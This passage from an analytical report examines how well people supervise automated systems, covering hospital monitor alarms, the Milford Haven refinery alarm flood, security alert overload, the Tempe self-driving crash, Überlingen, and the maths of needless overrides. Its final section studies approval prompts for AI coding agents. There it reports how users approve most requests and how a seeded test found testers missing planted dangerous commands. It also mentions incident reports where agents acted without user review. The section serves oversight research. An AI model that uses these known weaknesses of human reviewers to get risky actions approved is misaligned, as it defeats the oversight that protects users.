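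*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) tested a lower oxygen alarm limit combined with a longer alarm delay in one neuroscience intensive-care unit, with a second unit as a control. Oxygen alarms became less frequent in the first unit and more frequent in the second. Mammone judged the change safe. The trial was randomised but had only one unit in each group, so other changes in either unit could have contributed to the difference.

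Better electrodes are the most attractive remedy in principle because they should prevent false alarms without hiding true ones. One hospital changed its electrodes daily and counted 46 per cent fewer alarms, but did not test whether chance could explain the drop. Controlled trials have found smaller benefits. In a randomised trial, disposable lead wires produced 29 per cent fewer alarms about failed or detached leads than reusable wires, but about as many alarms from signal interference. Mammone tested new electrodes with daily skin preparation and found no reduction in equipment alarms, in critical heart-rhythm alarms or in the share of those that were false.

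### Adjusting the settings for each patient

A few patients usually produce most of the alarms, so staff can concentrate on those patients. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of this approach on eight children's units. On four of the units, staff at the daily safety meeting received a list of up to four patients with the most serious-sounding alarms and discussed how to reduce those alarms. They agreed on a change in 62 per cent of discussions. Most often they stopped monitoring the child altogether or monitored only when the child was asleep or unsupervised.

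Children whose alarms the staff discussed had 135 fewer alarms per day afterwards. But comparable children whose alarms the staff did not discuss also had 38 fewer, probably because researchers had picked them when their alarm counts were unusually high. The discussions therefore reduced alarms by at most 97 a day, and the comparison was not randomised. Any before-and-after study that selects the patients with the most alarms will overstate the benefit for the same reason.

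Across whole units, the trial found 2 fewer alarms per patient per day, with a confidence interval from 7 fewer to 6 more. Bonafide and colleagues attribute this result to the low number of discussions, 0.85 per unit per day. The arithmetic supports their explanation, since saving 97 alarms for each of 0.85 patients a day on a unit of about 17 averages roughly 5 fewer per patient, which the trial was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. None of the emergency calls for discussed patients was related to the changes. The trial did not measure whether nurses responded faster to the remaining alarms.

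### Trials that measured responses or outcomes

Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, measured how quickly nurses in an Istanbul hospital responded to alarms. In one intensive-care unit, 62 nurses worked for 15 days with a laminated checklist under each monitor, while 53 nurses in three other units worked as usual. With the checklist, average response times fell from 43.0 to 35.2 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 35.5 to 30.1 for medium-priority ones and from 13.0 to 10.0 for critical ones. Response times hardly changed in the control units, which had no critical alarms to compare.

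The number of alarms did not fall much, so the improvement may show that nurses can respond faster when reminded, or that nurses in a single unit tried harder while researchers watched. Several control-group results, including the mean and spread of response times to medium-priority alarms, are identical to the last decimal in the before and after measurements. This would be surprising in two separate 24-hour observations and is another reason for caution. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

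An earlier study with no control group, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), found that the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9 to 46.9 per cent after nurses received a manual. More than half still got an ineffective response, such as silencing the alarm without looking for its cause. It is also unclear how long such gains last. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published since 2019 and found little direct evidence of sustained improvement.

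The most informative recent trial measured patient harm directly. Many hospitals place pressure sensors on beds and chairs that sound an alarm when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, asked 18 Australian wards to use fewer of these alarms or none, starting in randomly chosen months. A committee of managers and clinicians decided beforehand that the alarms were worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days.

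Wards that reduced the alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, with an upper confidence limit just under 2. Wards that eliminated them had an estimated 0.90 more, with a limit of 3.68, so the trial could not show that eliminating alarms is acceptable. Patients on those wards slept better. Many wards did not follow their instructions. Those meant to have no alarms had none in only 29 of 45 monthly records. Such lapses make the conditions more alike, which in this kind of trial favours the conclusion that a change is harmless.

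Reducing these alarms may have made little difference because they leave so little time to act. Pu and colleagues cite earlier observations that 52 per cent of them are false and that a nurse who is not already in the room takes 65 seconds on average to respond. An unsteady patient can fall within a few seconds of standing up. By the time a nurse arrives, the patient will usually have fallen already or be safely on their feet, and reducing false alarms would not change that.

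### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Alarms from different patients on a hospital ward are mostly unrelated, but in an oil refinery, pipes and vessels connect the equipment, so one fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. The alarm rate is then highest when operators most need to understand the plant.

This happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated and published *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). An electrical storm that morning disturbed several parts of the plant. While the operators tried to restore normal running, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid passed through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which was not built to carry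 it. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded around five hours after the first disturbance. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took 8 seconds to check, as in the simulated chemical plant of Manzey and colleagues, checking them all would have taken about 37 minutes of work. The two operators had 22 minutes between them, so even perfectly attentive people could not have kept up. This was overload, and calling it alarm fatigue would wrongly suggest that more diligent operators would have managed.

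The investigators found too many alarms with poorly chosen priorities, and screens that gave no overview of the process. An operator therefore could not easily see that far more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. They recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. They also recommended that the plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator responding to an alarm, much as Bainbridge had argued for automatic shutdown a decade earlier.

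### How many alarms an operator can manage

Two documents supply most of the limits that plants now use. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published *EEMUA 191*, a British guide to alarm systems, in 1999. The International Society of Automation published *ISA-18.2*, an American standard, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. *EEMUA 191* rates the average number of alarms per operator in steady operation as follows.

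| Average alarm rate | Rating in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| More than 1 per minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Less than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2 has almost the same limits. Under the standard, about 150 alarms per day (one every 10 minutes) is very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 (one every 5 minutes) is the most an operator can manage. A nurse's position covering two of the San Francisco beds would have received 374 audible alarms per day.

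A daily average can hide a flood of alarms. An operator who gets 100 alarms in 10 minutes and 50 during the rest of the day averages about one every 10 minutes. Both documents therefore also set limits for short periods. For the 10 minutes after a major upset, EEMUA 191 classes fewer than 10 alarms as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as definitely excessive. The operators at Milford Haven each received about 125 per 10 minutes. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and recommends that operators spend less than about 1 per cent of their time in one.

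These figures largely reflect what experienced people find tolerable, not experiments that raised the alarm rate until operators began to miss things. EEMUA 191 drew on *The Management of Alarm Systems* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998), research for the Health and Safety Executive based on plant visits and operator surveys. ISA-18.2 calls its targets approximate and says they depend on the process, the operator's skill and the displays. The workload also depends on how long each alarm takes to resolve. An alarm may take only one click, but two alarms in 10 minutes that each need five minutes of diagnosis would occupy the operator completely.

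Alarm-rate limits can help show that a system is overloaded, since few people would consider an alarm every minute acceptable. But meeting the limits does not show that an operator will respond to an important alarm. A safety case that cites ISA-18.2 compliance as evidence of human response still needs a measured response rate.

### Reviewing every alarm for a required action

Both documents define an alarm by the response it requires. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal may belong in a log or on a display, but it should not be an alarm. Plants apply this definition in a review called rationalisation, in which engineers and operators go through the alarms one at a time and ask:

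1. What condition does the alarm report, and what could cause it?
2. What should the operator do about it?
3. What happens if nobody responds?
4. How long does the operator have before it is too late?
5. Does another alarm already call for the same action?

The team removes any alarm that requires no action or duplicates another. It prioritizes the remaining alarms by the severity of the consequence and the time available to respond, then sets each threshold to leave enough time to act. It records these decisions and the correct response to each alarm, so that operators can look up what to do and nobody can later change a limit without a reason.

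Hospital studies mostly leave out the fourth question. Asking it would have raised doubts about the bed alarms in Australia before anyone counted falls. If the time available is shorter than a realistic response time, the plant needs automatic protection instead of an alarm.

Reviewing alarms individually does not prevent alarm floods, however. When a compressor stops, low-flow and low-pressure alarms may sound all over the plant, and each might be justified during normal operation. Engineers can program the system to suppress alarms that predictably follow a known event, but this could also suppress an alarm with a different cause.

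### Alert overload in computer security teams

Security analysts, who investigate software alerts about possible network attacks, have the same trouble as nurses in defining a false alarm. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked analysts about these alerts and found that many of the so-called false ones correctly reported unusual activity with a legitimate explanation. They resemble the valid but non-actionable alarms in intensive care. A more accurate detector would still raise them, because it would have no information that, for example, an administrator had planned the activity.

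In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked participants to decide whether simulated alerts were real attacks. False alerts made up 50 per cent of the alerts for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised, but the group with more false alerts took 40 per cent longer. Its precision (the share of the alerts it called attacks that really were attacks) was also 47 per cent lower.

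Precision depends on the base rate, just as an alarm's positive predictive value does, so the lower precision does not mean that the analysts' judgement got worse. For an analyst who recognises 80 per cent of real attacks and mistakes 20 per cent of false alerts for attacks, precision would fall from 80 to 39 per cent between the two conditions. The slowdown is more telling, because an equally skilled group should not have needed more time.

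Participants in the experiment worked through the alerts they were given, while a real team has to deal with whatever arrives during a shift. An analyst who needs 10 minutes per alert can examine 48 in eight hours. At 14 minutes per alert, the analyst can examine only 34, and the other 14 are left for the next shift, which has its own alerts to examine. An attack among those 14 may go unexamined for hours, even though every analyst would have recognised it. Testing analysts only on alerts they have opened would miss this failure, so a team also needs to measure how long alerts wait and how many it never opens.

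## Counting missed and needless interventions

Response times and response rates show whether people react, but a quick intervention does no good if the system was right. Counting missed and needless interventions requires working out what the system would have done if left alone.

### What would have happened without the intervention

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 lesser crashes and incidents in the 18 months before one of them killed a pedestrian. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the person at the wheel took over, steered away and hit a parked car. This was over-intervention if the test car would have avoided the other vehicle by itself, but a good result if it would have crashed head-on, and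 we can't tell which from the damage alone.

Logs of ordinary driving also don't show which interventions were needed. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that some drivers may switch automation off needlessly, since it is unclear whether the system would have coped. Drivers also switch it off because they enjoy driving or because the car's behaviour embarrasses them. Counting every disengagement as a rescue would therefore overstate how useful supervisors are.

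Simulation is one of three ways to estimate what would have happened if the person had not intervened. Analysts rebuild the situation in a model and let the system continue without the person. They can vary whatever nobody measured exactly, such as a pedestrian's walking speed, and report how often harm follows. The result depends on the model, and the company that built the system often builds the model too.

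A replay feeds the recorded inputs back into the same software to see what it would have done. This requires fewer assumptions, but it works only until the software's action would have changed the scene. Once the software brakes, for instance, the recording no longer shows how the driver behind would have reacted. Forecasts avoid this problem. Predicting a student's grades in an experiment does not change them, so researchers can score both the system's prediction and the person's against the actual grades.

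In a study with comparison groups, a supervisor watches a random selection of cases and nobody watches the rest. The difference in harm between the groups is the net effect of supervision, so nobody has to judge whether each intervention was needed. This method is not an option for cars on public roads, but it is feasible for software working on copies of files.

### Failures that give no signal

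In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes, people whose automation was constantly reliable detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

People who see several failures in one session learn to expect them, but real supervisors usually don't. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, studied automation that failed only once. Sessions lasted half an hour, and more people caught a failure in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, whether the task was simple or they had several complex tasks. People with a single complex task caught it equally well early and late. The misses in the simple task resemble the decline in attention that Mackworth found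 in long watches, while those in the busiest condition probably come from competing work. A supervisor with one absorbing task may do better than one who is bored or overloaded.

Drivers can also fail to act on something they are looking at. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees in a car that drove itself around a test track behind another vehicle, at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about 3 seconds away. To stop in time, a driver had to brake within roughly 1.6 seconds. Steering around the obstacle was easier because there was no other traffic. The obstacle had also been briefly visible about 14 seconds before the car would reach it.

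| Drivers | Preparation and reminders | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief instruction to supervise | Braked by itself | 6 steered, 1 of them before the car braked |
| 16 | Written manual, warnings for looking away | Nothing | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | Class on the system's limits, warnings for looking away | Nothing | 7 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | The same class, warnings for looking away or letting go of the wheel | Nothing | 9 hit the obstacle |

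When the car did nothing, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent. The groups are too small to rank the methods of preparation, but neither the class nor the reminders came close to solving the problem. The reminders did stop drivers from looking away for long. More than a third of the first group looked away for over 8 seconds at a stretch, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared, but nobody in the second group looked away for that long. In the last group, seven of the nine drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel beforehand.

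Victor and colleagues conclude that many of these drivers saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Looking away still played some part, as 6 of those 16 had glanced off the road in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who avoided the obstacle.

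These drivers knew they were in a test, with a safety driver on board, and a few said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. More people might act if a real car blocked the road. But the test drivers had only half an hour to get used to a reliable car, whereas an owner may have years.

The first group also shows that an intervention can be needless but still reasonable given what the driver knew, so the two need separate judgements. The car in that group was going to stop by itself, so all six drivers who steered did so needlessly. But the same steering prevented a crash in the other groups, and drivers could not reliably tell which kind of car they were in. A count of over-interventions should include the six, because it measures what supervision adds, but drivers should not be trained to stop steering in that situation.

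Experiencing a failure does not protect people for long. All 16 drivers in the second group had felt the car drift out of its lane 15 minutes before they reached the rubbish bag, but nearly a third still hit it. In the simulator experiment in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers' trust fell after a failure and then recovered completely. They watched more closely from the moment the failure began, but only until it ended.

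The kind of failure matters too. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made the steering fail without warning and found that response times depended on the severity of the failure and how mentally occupied the driver was. Their model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible scenarios. A detection rate measured with one sudden, obvious fault therefore can't be assumed to hold for slow or subtle ones.

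### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
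|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2–1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
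| 0.02 s | Still moving at 63 km/h | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was supposed to intervene if necessary during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began.

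She was streaming a television programme. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction.

Whether this was under-intervention depends on what an attentive person could have done. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, on a lit road with a clear view. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds a full stop takes from the time to impact. But in that time a braking car covers only about half the distance it would without braking, so the driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking fully.

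That is longer than the 1.14-second average for professional test drivers in the manufacturers' records, but here the driver would have had to notice the woman without a takeover request. Some attentive drivers would also have waited to see whether the car would brake, as some did on Volvo's track. The evidence supports little more than the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

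The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's self-driving division contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable system too little. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It cited the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

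Uber's practices matter most for estimating human performance. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two people per car to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Those infrequent checks had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had received a performance award and had a clean disciplinary record, though her record mostly reflected how rarely anyone checked. A company that wants to claim its human supervisors are attentive has to sample their behaviour at random, because complaints and crashes reveal only a few of the lapses.

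*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* points out that a driver needs time to regain awareness of the situation, and a sudden failure may not leave enough. The driver in the Tempe crash probably did have enough time. Because the time available differs between cases, anyone judging a supervisor has to calculate the time budget first.

Simulations also tested whether avoiding the crash required a human to intervene. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to prevent interference with its own system. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, with no action by the driver. The factory braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking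 in a straight line at constant speed. But an outside laboratory, Thatcham Research, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

In Uber's own simulation, revised software braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is weaker evidence because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to prevent when they revised it.

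Uber later put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. The cameras would have caught this operator looking away, but they would not help someone who watches the road and waits for the car to brake.

### Overriding a system that was right

Much of the evidence on the opposite error comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts. In three of them, the task was to use application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, it was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether a statistical model or a person (usually themselves) would make the forecasts that determined their pay. Before choosing, some had watched the model make forecasts,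 some had seen a person's results, some both and some neither.

The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in those about states. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The 741 participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83 per cent of them had seen it outperform the person. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model, but seeing a person's larger mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in the person.

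The model was more accurate than people but still made large errors. In the first experiment, it missed a student's true rank by 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's visible error became smaller. People may therefore be much less inclined to abandon a system that is right 99 times in 100, although neither result rules out that a single spectacular mistake could still discourage them from using it.

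Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. A designer could therefore let people adjust a recommendation within narrow limits. This would cap the damage from a needless change but also stop people from fully correcting a large error.

None of this shows how often working professionals are wrong to overrule a recommendation. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than human forecasters on average. That is a reason to suspect routine overrides, but the review compared people and formulas working separately. A doctor who overrules a formula only when she has information it doesn't use could still improve on it. An organisation can measure this for its own staff by saving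 the system's original recommendation beside the final decision and scoring both.

Overriding a correct instruction can be fatal. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, according to the official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both had a collision-avoidance system that gives the two crews coordinated instructions, so that one climbs while the other descends.

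In the aviation journalist David Learmount's account, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they were already doing so when their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They kept descending. The controller repeated the instruction to descend 7 seconds later, which may have confirmed their decision, and they also ignored a later advisory to climb faster. The 757's crew had immediately obeyed their own system's instruction to descend.

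If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's plan might also have worked if the 757 had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the collision-avoidance system. Investigators quoted by FlightGlobal said the system's design allows crews only to follow an advisory once it is issued. The Tupolev's crew made the wrong choice, but they were obeying a controller, as pilots normally do. Aviation Safety Network lists among the causes that the regulations were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the air traffic service, Skyguide, had tolerated having a single controller on duty during quiet nights. Skyguide drew the widest criticism in the final report, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

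In the forecasting experiments and at Überlingen, a person did the job and decided whether to follow the machine's advice. In Tempe and on Volvo's track, the machine did the job and a person supervised it. A pilot who ignores an advisory continues with the human plan, while a driver who does nothing leaves the car in charge. The same reluctance to change course therefore leads to neglected advice in the first setting and under-intervention in the second. The rate at which people reject forecasts should not be used as the rate at which they would needlessly stop a running system.

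### When a supervisor causes more errors than they prevent

Even a small rate of needless overrides can cancel the benefit of supervision, because correct actions usually far outnumber errors. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Its supervisor corrects 70 per cent of the errors but also overrides 3 per cent of the correct actions, and half of those overrides cause a new error. The supervisor then removes 70 errors but adds about 149, raising the total from 100 to about 179.

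| | Number of actions | Errors after supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 100 | 30 left uncorrected |
| Correct actions | 9,900 | About 149 caused by 297 overrides |
| Total | 10,000 | About 179 |

The supervisor raises the system's error rate from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent, despite catching most errors and leaving 97 per cent of correct actions untouched, either of which would sound good in a safety case.

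To find the break-even point, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors the supervisor corrects, o the share of correct actions they override and h the share of those overrides that do harm. Supervision reduces the number of errors when:

e × c > (1 − e) × o × h

The break-even override rate is therefore:

o = (e × c) / ((1 − e) × h) = 0.007 / 0.495 ≈ 1.4%

A supervisor with this record has to override fewer than about 1 correct action in 70 to be worth having. This limit gets stricter as the system improves. With the same values of c and h, the limit is 16 per cent of correct actions for a system that errs in 10 per cent of its actions, but only 0.14 per cent for one that errs in 0.1 per cent. A helpful supervisor can therefore become harmful when the system improves, even if the supervisor's behaviour does not change.

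The inequality leaves out the errors that the supervisor misses, because they would also have happened without a supervisor. A reviewer can therefore decide whether a supervisor is better than none by examining only the interventions. In this example, supervision breaks even when one intervention in three is needed. Only 70 of the supervisor's 367 interventions, or 19 per cent, were needed.

Measuring missed errors is harder. After the supervisor has finished, 30 errors remain among the 9,633 actions left alone, or about 1 in 320. A reviewer who rechecks 300 of those actions will find about one error on average. The organisation can get evidence much faster with a seeded test, in which it plants a known fault in normal work to see whether the supervisor catches it. But the faults have to be rare and varied. If they turn up every hour, supervisors will learn to expect them, and the test will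 overstate how well they do the rest of the time.

Small samples can also be too small to show whether the error rate is below the break-even point. If a supervisor overrides 10 out of 1,000 correct actions, the best estimate is 1 per cent, which is well below that point, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, a range that includes it. An experiment comparing two groups would need about 3,500 actions in each to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.8 per cent.

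### When a miss costs far more than a needless stop

So far every error has counted the same. If an uncorrected error does more damage than a harmful override, supervision can reduce total damage even though it increases the number of errors. In the example, the supervisor prevents 70 errors and causes about 149, so supervision reduces total damage if an uncorrected error does more than about 2.1 times as much damage as a harmful override.

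Suppose a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a harmful override, as when the system might delete a customer's only copy of their data and a needless stop only delays a report. If a harmful override counts as 1 unit of harm, the system alone would do 10,000 units through its 100 errors per 10,000 actions. With the supervisor, the 30 remaining errors would add 3,000 units and the harmful overrides 149, for a total of about 3,150. The supervisor nearly doubles the number of errors but reduces the harm by more than two thirds. At this ratio, even someone who overrode every correct action would do less harm than the unsupervised system, though no work would get done. The calculation doesn't count lost work or other harmless interruptions.

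It also assumes that the supervisor catches serious errors as often as minor ones. Someone checking a coding agent might spot every misspelt file name and miss the one serious software defect. They could then correct 70 per cent of the errors while preventing very little of the damage. A safety case should therefore report the share corrected separately for the most serious errors.

### Why reducing one error can increase the other

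Telling supervisors to catch more errors may only make them intervene on weaker evidence. In signal detection terms, their criterion would shift while their sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell good actions from bad, stayed the same. The supervisor in the example has a d′ of about 2.4. The table shows what happens if that person becomes more or less willing to intervene at the same d′.

| Errors corrected | Correct actions overridden | Final error rate | Cost per 10,000 actions if a miss costs 100 times as much |
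|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 6.6% | 1,650 |
| 70% | 3% | 1.8% | 3,150 |
| 53% | 1% | 0.96% | 4,740 |
| 37% | 0.3% | 0.78% | 6,350 |
| None (no supervisor) | None | 1.0% | 10,000 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the supervisor most reluctant to intervene gives the best result of these, and the most eager one multiplies the error rate by more than six. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a needless intervention, the order reverses. As with an alarm threshold, how readily a supervisor should intervene depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

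Organisations set that level whether they mean to or not. Uber expected its operators to take over in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. That rule discourages needless takeovers, but an operator who waits to be sure uses up part of the time budget. A company that investigates every stoppage but never asks about near misses also encourages its supervisors to wait. One that punishes supervisors after every accident can expect them to stop the system at the slightest doubt.

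Higher stakes can also change how people watch. Ebinger and colleagues found that drivers monitored more and took over more often when the simulated risk was higher. The extra takeovers could reflect a lower threshold for acting, but a driver who has been watching the traffic may also be better at judging when to act.

To reduce both errors at once, supervisors need to get better at telling a good action from a bad one. Clearer information about the system's next action, more time to check it, or fewer competing tasks could help. An organisation that introduces any of these changes, or a new training course, should measure both error rates before and after. Otherwise, a course that raised the share of system errors that supervisors corrected from 70 to 90 per cent would look like a success, even if it had moved everyone from the second row of the table to the first.

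## Asking people to approve an agent's actions and check its work

People who supervise AI agents have an advantage over drivers and refinery operators, because an agent can stop and wait for them. Many agents use an approval prompt, which shows a proposed action and lets the person allow or refuse it. The agent doesn't take the action until the person answers, so taking five minutes instead of five seconds hardly affects safety. Safety depends on whether the person can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and whether they keep trying to after a hundred requests.

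### What the prompt leaves to the person

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has the most published data on approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer that can do anything from listing files to erasing them.

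An approval prompt avoids several problems that make other interventions fail, because it appears before any harm occurs, is hard to miss, and can be refused with one click. But it appears for almost every action of a given type, like an alarm with a very low threshold. The person still has to work out which request is dangerous.

The text of an approval prompt may not help the user much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code setup.py contains, and the user can't tell what that is without opening the file, however long they study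 the prompt.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published a few months earlier, put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate doesn't show it, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

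Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. One reviewer reads everything and refuses those 5, plus 25 harmless requests because she wants the work done differently. Another reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97 per cent, but the first catches every dangerous request and the second usually catches none. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing.

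Finding out which kind of reviewer is at work requires a seeded test.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic ran such a test and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

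The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 per cent). Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The company reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

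| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second line of defence. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the check. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people as well, so anyone writing a safety case can't simply multiply the two miss rates.

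Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. That is a much steeper proportional fall than in the laboratory studies of long watches, where detections fell by between an eighth and a third. But each tester received only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to swap in the command, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included the people who clicked fastest.

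Even if the prompts caused the fall, the test can't show whether the testers had stopped noticing them, grown tired or learned to discount them, as nurses learn which alarms can wait.

### How far the result applies

The testers had no stake in the code, and reading each command only slowed them down. People working on their own projects have more reason to be careful, which suggests that 13.6 per cent is too low for them. Two other features of the test suggest that the figure is too high. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real one may look harmless, like setup.py.

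Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing approval prompts in its own product. The study does not list the planted commands or report how many harmless requests the testers refused. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse anything.

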